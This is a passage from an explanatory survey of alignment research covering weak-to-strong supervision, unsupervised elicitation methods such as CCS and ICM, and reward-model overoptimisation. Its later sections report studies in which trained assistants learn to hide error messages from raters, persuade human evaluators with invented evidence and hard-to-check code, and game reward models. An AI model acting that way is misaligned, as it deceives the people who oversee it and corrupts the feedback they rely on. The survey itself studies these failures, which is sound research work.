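| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

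On general knowledge, the network accounted for almost all the difference. On maths, the student did nearly as well with a random sample of the supervisor's labels as with the selected ones, although the supervisor solved only about 4% of the competition problems. On chess, the student did better with the selected labels than with the true ones, even though about 5% of the selected labels disagreed with the official solutions. When the researchers replaced those moves with the official ones, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine often rated the supervisor's move as stronger than the official one.

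Most of the benefit on chess therefore came from which puzzles the network chose. It tended to choose easier ones, but this doesn't explain the result for the largest student, which scored only 35.9% when it trained on random labels from equally easy puzzles. The gains also accumulated when each student became the supervisor of a larger one. A chain that started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved 6.9% of the puzzles ended with a 14-billion-parameter model that solved 48.2%.

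The method has limits. A network trained on multiple-choice questions worked less well on chess, so a company would need known answers in the same format as its real task. With another family of models, the largest student reached only 41.5% on the chess puzzles, compared with 54.5% when trained on true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work. The method can't be applied directly to a nurse's labels, because it reads the last layer of the model that produces the labels. A company could try to predict the nurse's errors from how long she took or how often she changed her mind, but these are probably much weaker clues.

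### Whether a small model errs like a person

All of these experiments use a small model's mistakes to represent human mistakes. People and models do struggle with some of the same questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people correctly answered 84.6% of the questions that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of those that at least three-quarters got wrong.

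Other tests found larger differences between what people and models find hard. People in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) had the most trouble with maths and algorithms and the least with images, while the order was reversed for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models failed more than 92% of the time on some spelling-puzzle words that people found easy. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the Dutch word-puzzle items that all three human judgements had got wrong.

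Whether the student can predict its supervisor's mistakes matters more for training than whether two supervisors find the same questions hard. Burns and colleagues warn that their setup is probably too optimistic in this respect. Large models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, but they have had much less practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. The large models may also have read human answers to similar questions before the experiment, which would make it easier to bring out the right answer. For questions that are beyond people, there may be no written answers to learn from.

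Human supervisors could be easier to learn from than small models because their mistakes may have less in common with the student's. Small and large models train on similar text and tend to share errors, and EM Posterior would strengthen those shared errors. If the supervisor is a nurse, comparing her labels with the student's own judgement might expose more of her mistakes.

Burns and colleagues suggest testing this directly, for example by having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. The company could run a similar test with its nurses, using yes-or-no medical questions with known answers. Suppose the nurses are right 80% of the time, and a student trained on true labels is right 96%. The company trains one student on the nurses' labels and another on true labels with 20% flipped at random. If the first student is right 82% of the time and the second 95%, their PGRs are 0.13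 and 0.94. Both sets of labels contain the same number of errors, so the difference would show that the student can learn the nurses' mistakes.

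## Using the standard a model has already absorbed

A language model learns by predicting a vast amount of human writing, including textbooks, arguments, corrections and apologies. Predicting it well seems to require some grasp of what people count as true, kind or helpful, and that grasp may be a better guide to the standard than the labels of a nurse who spends ninety seconds on each answer. If so, further training only has to get the model to apply a standard it has already learned, which researchers call *elicitation*.

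Some weak-to-strong methods rely on the standard a model has already absorbed when they let a student model's answers override its supervisor's labels. Unsupervised elicitation doesn't use the supervisor's labels at all. But the text the model learned from also contains common misconceptions, flattery and the opinions of every political party, so a method without labels needs another way to pick out the right concept.

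### Finding truth by its logic

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to single it out by logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they hoped that few other features inside a model would behave this way. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier, called a *probe*, reads the model's internal activity for each statement and returns a probability that it is true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises the average of

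$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, since the probe could otherwise output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Its accuracy also stayed high when the researchers put wrong answers to other questions in the prompt, which cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%.

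*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the hope about other features was wrong, by proving that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe that always accepts "Yes" for questions with an odd number of letters and "No" for the rest is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident.

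The probe finds whichever feature stands out most in the model's activity. When Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes could no longer tell good reviews from bad, and many detected the added word perfectly instead. In another test, the probes learned the opinion of a character called Alice. Unlike tracking a random word, following Alice was a reasonable reading of the prompt, which described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies.

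### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement, that the labels should be predictable from one another. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims $x_i$ and looks for the true-or-false labels $y_i$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled claims}) - I(D).$$

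Here $D$ is the labelled set, and the sum is its *mutual predictability*. To compute each term, the software puts the other claims and their labels in the model's prompt, adds claim $x_i$, and reads the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the company wants labels for four claims about nursing:

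1. Admitting a dosing mistake is better than hiding it.
2. Hiding a dosing mistake is better than admitting it.
3. Saying "I don't know" is better than guessing.
4. Guessing is better than saying "I don't know".

Exactly one of the first two claims should be true, and exactly one of the last two. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1.

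| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Rule they suggest | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | Be honest | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, false, true | Save face | 60% | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | None obvious | 20% | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| All true | Always say "true" | 95% | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

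The honest labels score highest, although nobody told the model that the company cares about honesty. Without the penalty, labelling everything true would score highest. The same would happen if $\alpha$ were 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from, because the penalty would then be too small to matter. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

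Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but 2,000 claims have far too many to try, so ICM builds up the set gradually.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model considers more probable, given all the others.
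4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the higher score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step, borrowed from simulated annealing, stops the search from getting stuck on its first tolerable answer. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

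### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The models judged solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) and which of two blog posts was written by a man.

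| Task | ICM's labels | True labels | Crowd workers' labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | | |

The blog post task has known answers, and models far outperform people at it. Five people who judged the same kind of pairs were right only about 60% of the time, so human labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. On Alpaca, ICM's advantage over crowd workers is smaller and easier to explain. Each training pair had one person's label, while the test used the majority of four, so ICM beat single raters, not a careful panel.

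ICM's labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than true labels with random errors added at the same rate. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiments, where random errors did less damage than a supervisor's systematic ones. A likely explanation is that ICM's errors are mistakes the model would have made anyway, so it learns nothing new from them.

The most ambitious test was training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers took 5,000 pairs of replies, used ICM to label which reply in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Wen,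 Ankner and colleagues' earlier summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that a similar assistant built on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

These scores came from the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant met a learned standard. On a benchmark with fixed answers, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. The human labels helped most on hard chat questions and some maths, where nearly all the other reward models scored close to chance. Good human labels can evidently still add something the model didn't already have.

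### What makes the method work

Much of the improvement is possible without the search. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave the models a few examples with random labels. Depending on the dataset, this alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. A model can't learn what is true from random labels, so the examples must mainly have shown it what kind of question it was answering.

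In a simpler method, the model labels some claims, software removes contradictions, and those labels serve as examples for the next batch. This method closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The result supports the idea that the models already had the relevant concepts, but it also makes ICM's scores weaker evidence for its particular formula.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The software treated labels as consistent only if answers with the same true label received the same label as each other. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, so the software in effect revealed that they were either all true or all false. A model that can recognize one of them as wrong then labels the others correctly too, so some of the 90.9% came from the true labels built into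 the software.

When they ran the original code, its accuracy on Alpaca pairs started at about 75% and fell to about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 examples. A developer without true labels wouldn't know when to stop. On the blog posts, they found that a model given no examples was right about 75% of the time. The original paper reported roughly 65%, possibly because its prompts ended in a stray space. With the higher baseline, the improvement attributable to ICM is much smaller.

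Using about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 also raised accuracy with true labels by roughly ten percentage points, while accuracy with the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or collapsed. The researchers didn't test ICM at that size. A model can learn something new from a large set of true labels, whereas elicitation is limited to what the model already knows.

### When another feature stands out more

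Wen and colleagues built one test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favors mentioning the sun. A company's house rules may be just as unrelated to what the model has learned, so a company that wants its chatbot never to recommend a particular brand has to state that rule explicitly.

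It is worse when the method finds a strong pattern other than the one the developer wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several unsupervised methods on data with such patterns. They also tested probes trained on an easy task with known answers, hoping these would carry over to a harder one.

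In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. It usually fell by less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than two after a change of tense. In another test, the model was prompted to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

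Unbalanced training data caused problems in some cases. The researchers tested whether models could spot malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training data was safe. Only a probe trained on the easy task, using the larger of two models, scored above 0.75 on AUC (where 0.5 is guessing), reaching 0.87. On maths problems, CCS got worse when every training example was correct but not when every example was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

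A third test mixed maths solutions with political statements, such as a defence of the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. The figure would approach 100% for an ideal method and be 50% for one that treated the two kinds of statement alike. It was below 60% for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method. If the company used such a method on replies to the bereaved woman, it might get a confident verdict on a question where people have different values.

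Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy questions, helped in some tests but not reliably. ICM was too expensive to run, so Canavan and colleagues used the simpler method of feeding labels back as examples, which had produced labels of similar accuracy. ICM would probably fail in the same way, because a professor's opinion also makes labels predictable from one another.

Such failures can go unnoticed, since people use these methods when they have no answers to check against. Even a few trusted labels would help. If ICM's labels match 45 of the company's 50 specialist verdicts, their estimated accuracy is 90%, give or take about eight percentage points, which rules out guessing.

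### Describing the flaws in the feedback

A model's existing concepts might also help when a developer knows that the feedback is biased. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) state the bias in every training prompt. After training, they ask the model for an answer that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator and rely on it to work out what that means.

Researchers trained a small Llama model on political responses written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each prompt describing the viewpoint. When asked for an unbiased response, the trained model treated opposing sides even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the descriptions were left out of training and 49.4% when they were shuffled. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions limited the damage from the biased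 data but didn't undo it. Feedback that all leans one way would be a harder test, because here the data leaned both ways and an unbiased response lay somewhere between the examples.

In a second experiment, a model checked simple sums and earned a reward for agreeing with the user, even when the user was wrong. The size of this reward varied, and the prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When asked to satisfy an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions, although three of the nine training runs failed. However, in about half the training examples, the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum was lower than the reward for correcting it. Training had therefore already rewarded honesty under fairly strict evaluators, and the final test required only a small extrapolation.

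### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ as

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM's score is a close relative that predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Without its minus sign, $\chi$ is also the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the model, so coherent answers are those with a short description.

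The most coherent set of answers may not include the most popular answer to each question. In the paper's example, a model expects 30% of people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. It expects more people to choose mustard for burgers (35%) and ketchup for chips (also 35%), but only 17.5% to choose that pair. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent, scoring −1.74 against −2.51. A coherent set of beliefs could in this way correct an answer that the model would get wrong on its own.

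Short descriptions are a familiar way to prevent a learner from memorising noise. Suppose a developer has true labels for $N$ questions and chooses answers that fit them, with a penalty for incoherence. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi^* + \log_2 e,$$

where $\chi^*$ is the coherence of the correct answers. The less surprising the truth is to the model, the better the guarantee.

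The guarantee is weak in practice. With 1,000 questions, 500 true labels and $\delta$ set at 5%, the formula guarantees at least 63% accuracy if the model gives each correct answer a 99% probability given the earlier correct answers. If each probability is 90%, the formula guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that a model closer to the source of the data gives a better worst-case bound, but cautions that this doesn't make coherence the best method in typical cases. The theorem doesn't apply when there are no labels. The paper suggests that the model's original training supplies the missing labels, but this is a conjecture.

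Their experiments are small. On sets of 100 maths problems, searching for coherent answers raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but a developer would need true labels to know which round that was. In another test, a very small model gave higher probabilities to GPT-5's deliberately deceptive solutions than to its honest ones when it read them separately. Measuring how well solutions to related problems predicted one another put the honest ones ahead. The authors argue that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. That may hold for someone hiding a single false step in a proof, but not for people whose false beliefs are sincere and consistent.

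### Whether a shared prejudice would win

TruthfulQA gives some reason for optimism. Its wrong answers are misconceptions that many people repeat, so a method that found the majority opinion would do badly. Even allowing for the leak, the models seem able to separate many of these misconceptions from the truth. But people have already corrected these misconceptions in encyclopedias and newspaper columns in the models' training data. There are few such corrections for a prejudice that hardly anyone has challenged in print. Shrivastava and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to fail where consistent, prominent human beliefs are wrong.

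Qiu and colleagues expect truth to prevail when the true answers are more coherent than the average set of answers the model would produce. This condition isn't enough. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to a set of answers based on a prejudice, 30% to the true set, and 1% to each of twenty others. The true set takes 1.74 bits to describe and the average is 2.35, so the condition holds. But the prejudiced set takes only 1 bit, so a search for the most coherent answers will return it.

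They also reply that, historically, wrong ideologies have almost always turned out to conflict with something new, as the defence of slavery did with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea isn't an observation, and a defender of slavery could remove the conflict by rejecting it or by denying that it covered enslaved people. Coherence requires giving up one of the conflicting beliefs but doesn't determine which. A search based on a language model would keep whichever belief fitted better with the rest of the writing the model was trained on, so the outcome would depend partly on who had been able to write.

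Coherence can also spread a style of answering to questions it doesn't suit. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer twelve scientific and four emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis contained the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose the setup that showed this effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

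In the imagined society, men are supposed to hide their grief. A model trained on that society's writing would label both "a widower should keep busy" and "a man shouldn't cry at work" as true, because each statement would make the other easier to predict.

A developer can use ICM's consistency check to oppose a particular prejudice. The company could require a reply to keep the same label when the bereaved person changes from a woman to a man. Praising comfort for widows but reserve for widowers would then count as a contradiction. This rule would come from the company's own view of fairness, and it would not affect a belief that everyone should hide their grief.

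## Training a system against the learned standard

Suppose the company's reward model gives scores that closely match the nurses' ratings on 1,000 of the chatbot's answers. The company then trains the chatbot to score as highly as possible. The answers may still not improve, because training changes which answers the chatbot writes. If the reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, the error hardly affects its average accuracy. But that answer may have the highest score, and training will then make the chatbot write more answers like it.

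*Reward-model overoptimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The chatbot writes $n$ answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, with quality and error both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will, on average, score 3.5 above the mean, but its quality will be only 1.8 above the mean. If the scores had no error, the selected answer's quality would average 2.5 above the mean.

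Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If an answer's score is $s$ above average, its expected quality above average is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(e)},$$

where $q$ is quality and $e$ is the error. Here the two variances are equal, so half of a high score is error.

When errors are normally distributed, choosing from more answers always helps, although the score rises by more than the quality does. This changes when large errors are more common. In the last column of the table, 99 answers in 100 have the same kind of error as before, but the hundredth has an error with a standard deviation of 20.

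| Answers to choose from | Quality of the winner, perfect scores | Normal errors | One error in 100 much larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Among 1,000 answers, about ten have these much larger errors, and one of those ten almost always gets the highest score. That score averages about 30, but the answer is hardly better than one picked at random. The software selects it without checking whether the score is plausible, although a person would suspect a mistake.

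The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on which answers they affect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an equal error in every score does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses reward models that rank either the best or the worst answers in reverse order. When the errors were among the best answers, results looked acceptable after a little optimisation and then collapsed. Ranking the best answers correctly was enough for training to work. A company should therefore test its reward model on the best answers the chatbot can produce, not just on typical ones.

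### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured overoptimisation. Measuring true quality with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they treated the score from a reward model with six billion parameters as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

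The researchers measured optimisation by how far the model had drifted from its starting point. Their measure $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's answers and the optimised model's. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 100 answers gives a $d$ of 1.9. Two curves fitted the improvement in true quality, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

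$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Suppose that for best-of-$n$ sampling $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Picking the best of 100 answers then improves quality by 1.18. The improvement peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

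Larger reward models suffered less from overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The researchers attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, because independent, normally distributed errors can't explain it. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after longer answers have stopped being better.

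As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this experiment left out overoptimisation caused by errors that raters share. The large reward model defined true quality, so its biases could not count as errors. With real raters, their shared errors would add to those of the reward model trained on their ratings.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL curve also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the *hacking threshold*.

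### Measurements on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much the number of comparisons matters. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the true quality. They then used the trained models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The highest true quality they could reach rose very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, a further improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well and would put the figure at about 150 million.

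They also prove an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified model with normally distributed quality:

$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. If the developer allows little divergence, more comparisons won't help, and if it has few comparisons, allowing more divergence won't help and may do harm. A developer that collects ten times as many comparisons should raise $K$ by only about 2.3.

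The slow growth persisted when random noise made about a third of the labels wrong. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a chatbot. Their measure of true quality was again a model.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning. The reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, 141 answers went from right to wrong, and only four went from wrong to right. The model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average.

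### When raters see only part of what happened

A reward model could predict ratings perfectly and still be a bad target if the raters lack information. AI systems increasingly run commands, search the web and edit files where their raters can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

In one example, an AI assistant installs a driver and can then try to install a second program, which works half the time. The rater sees only a log. Installing the second program is worth 11 points, stopping after the driver 1, a failure that appears in the log −4, and a failure that the assistant hides −5. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped and that it hid a failure, and so values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

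| What the assistant does | Average value to the rater | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs every result | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error message | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stops after the driver | −2.0 | 1.0 |

RLHF will teach this assistant to hide errors, because an incomplete log looks better to the rater than a visible failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The rater in the example already suspects that a missing entry means a hidden failure, but would have to be more than 83% sure of it before honest logging looked best.

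A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a missing entry means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would value that log at −4.4. Trying the second installation and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it the same way. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

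"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them wouldn't solve the problem.

Taking the rater's beliefs into account can help. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the rater's choices can't show how much they value each kind of success.

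Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary RLHF treats that approval as feedback on what the hand did, but Lang and Forré would treat it as feedback on what the rater believed the hand did.

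Suppose a rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand in a video has grasped the ball, and gives the video 8 out of 10. The rater gives 0 to a second video that clearly shows a miss. If a miss is worth 0, a grasp must be worth 10, because 80% of 10 is 8. A system that knows what really happened can then give 0 to a hand that only seems to grasp the ball. Without the second video, the first rating could equally have come from a rater who values a grasp and a miss at 8 each.

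Nobody can list everything a rater believes, so Lang and Forré suggest using an AI model to simulate those beliefs. The developer could prompt the model to think like a typical rater, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. The developer would fit the reward to that model's internal features, then apply it to the features of a more capable model that reads the full record. Lang and Forré call the simulation the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. The simulation also can't help with faults that raters never notice, because the ratings contain no information about how bad raters would consider them.

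### Whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot

As described earlier, raters miss more errors when the wording is confident, so a model might learn to exploit such weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

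Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from the models trained with RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
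|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which items it got wrong can't explain the increase. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The question-answering models contradicted themselves less and invented more convincing evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these models' errors misled people far less often.

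Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the claim that this was ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. The trained model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

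Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed close to 50%. They then cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

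The finding that the original models fooled people still stands, but the corrected experiment is a good reason to doubt that RLHF usually has this effect. The original is better evidence for a narrower claim, that training improves persuasion when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This could also happen without a software bug, if the questions are too hard for both the model and its raters. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

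### Limiting drift

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. If $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the trained system and $\pi_0$ the starting model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0).$$

In theory, the best system under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two answers started out equally likely and one scores 5 points higher, that answer becomes 148 times as likely as the other when $\lambda$ is 1, but only 2.7 times as likely when $\lambda$ is 5.

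The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended on how far the trained model had drifted, with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer still has to work out how much drift is safe.

Accuracy can fall even when drift is small. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the estimated KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. Papers measure divergence in different ways, so these figures may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues', but they suggest that a divergence limit borrowed from another project could be far too loose.

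### Using several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models on the same ratings and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models give an ordinary answer scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and a strange one 3, 4, 5, 11 and 12. The strange answer has the higher average (7 against 6), but training on the minimum score would favour the ordinary one (5 against 3).

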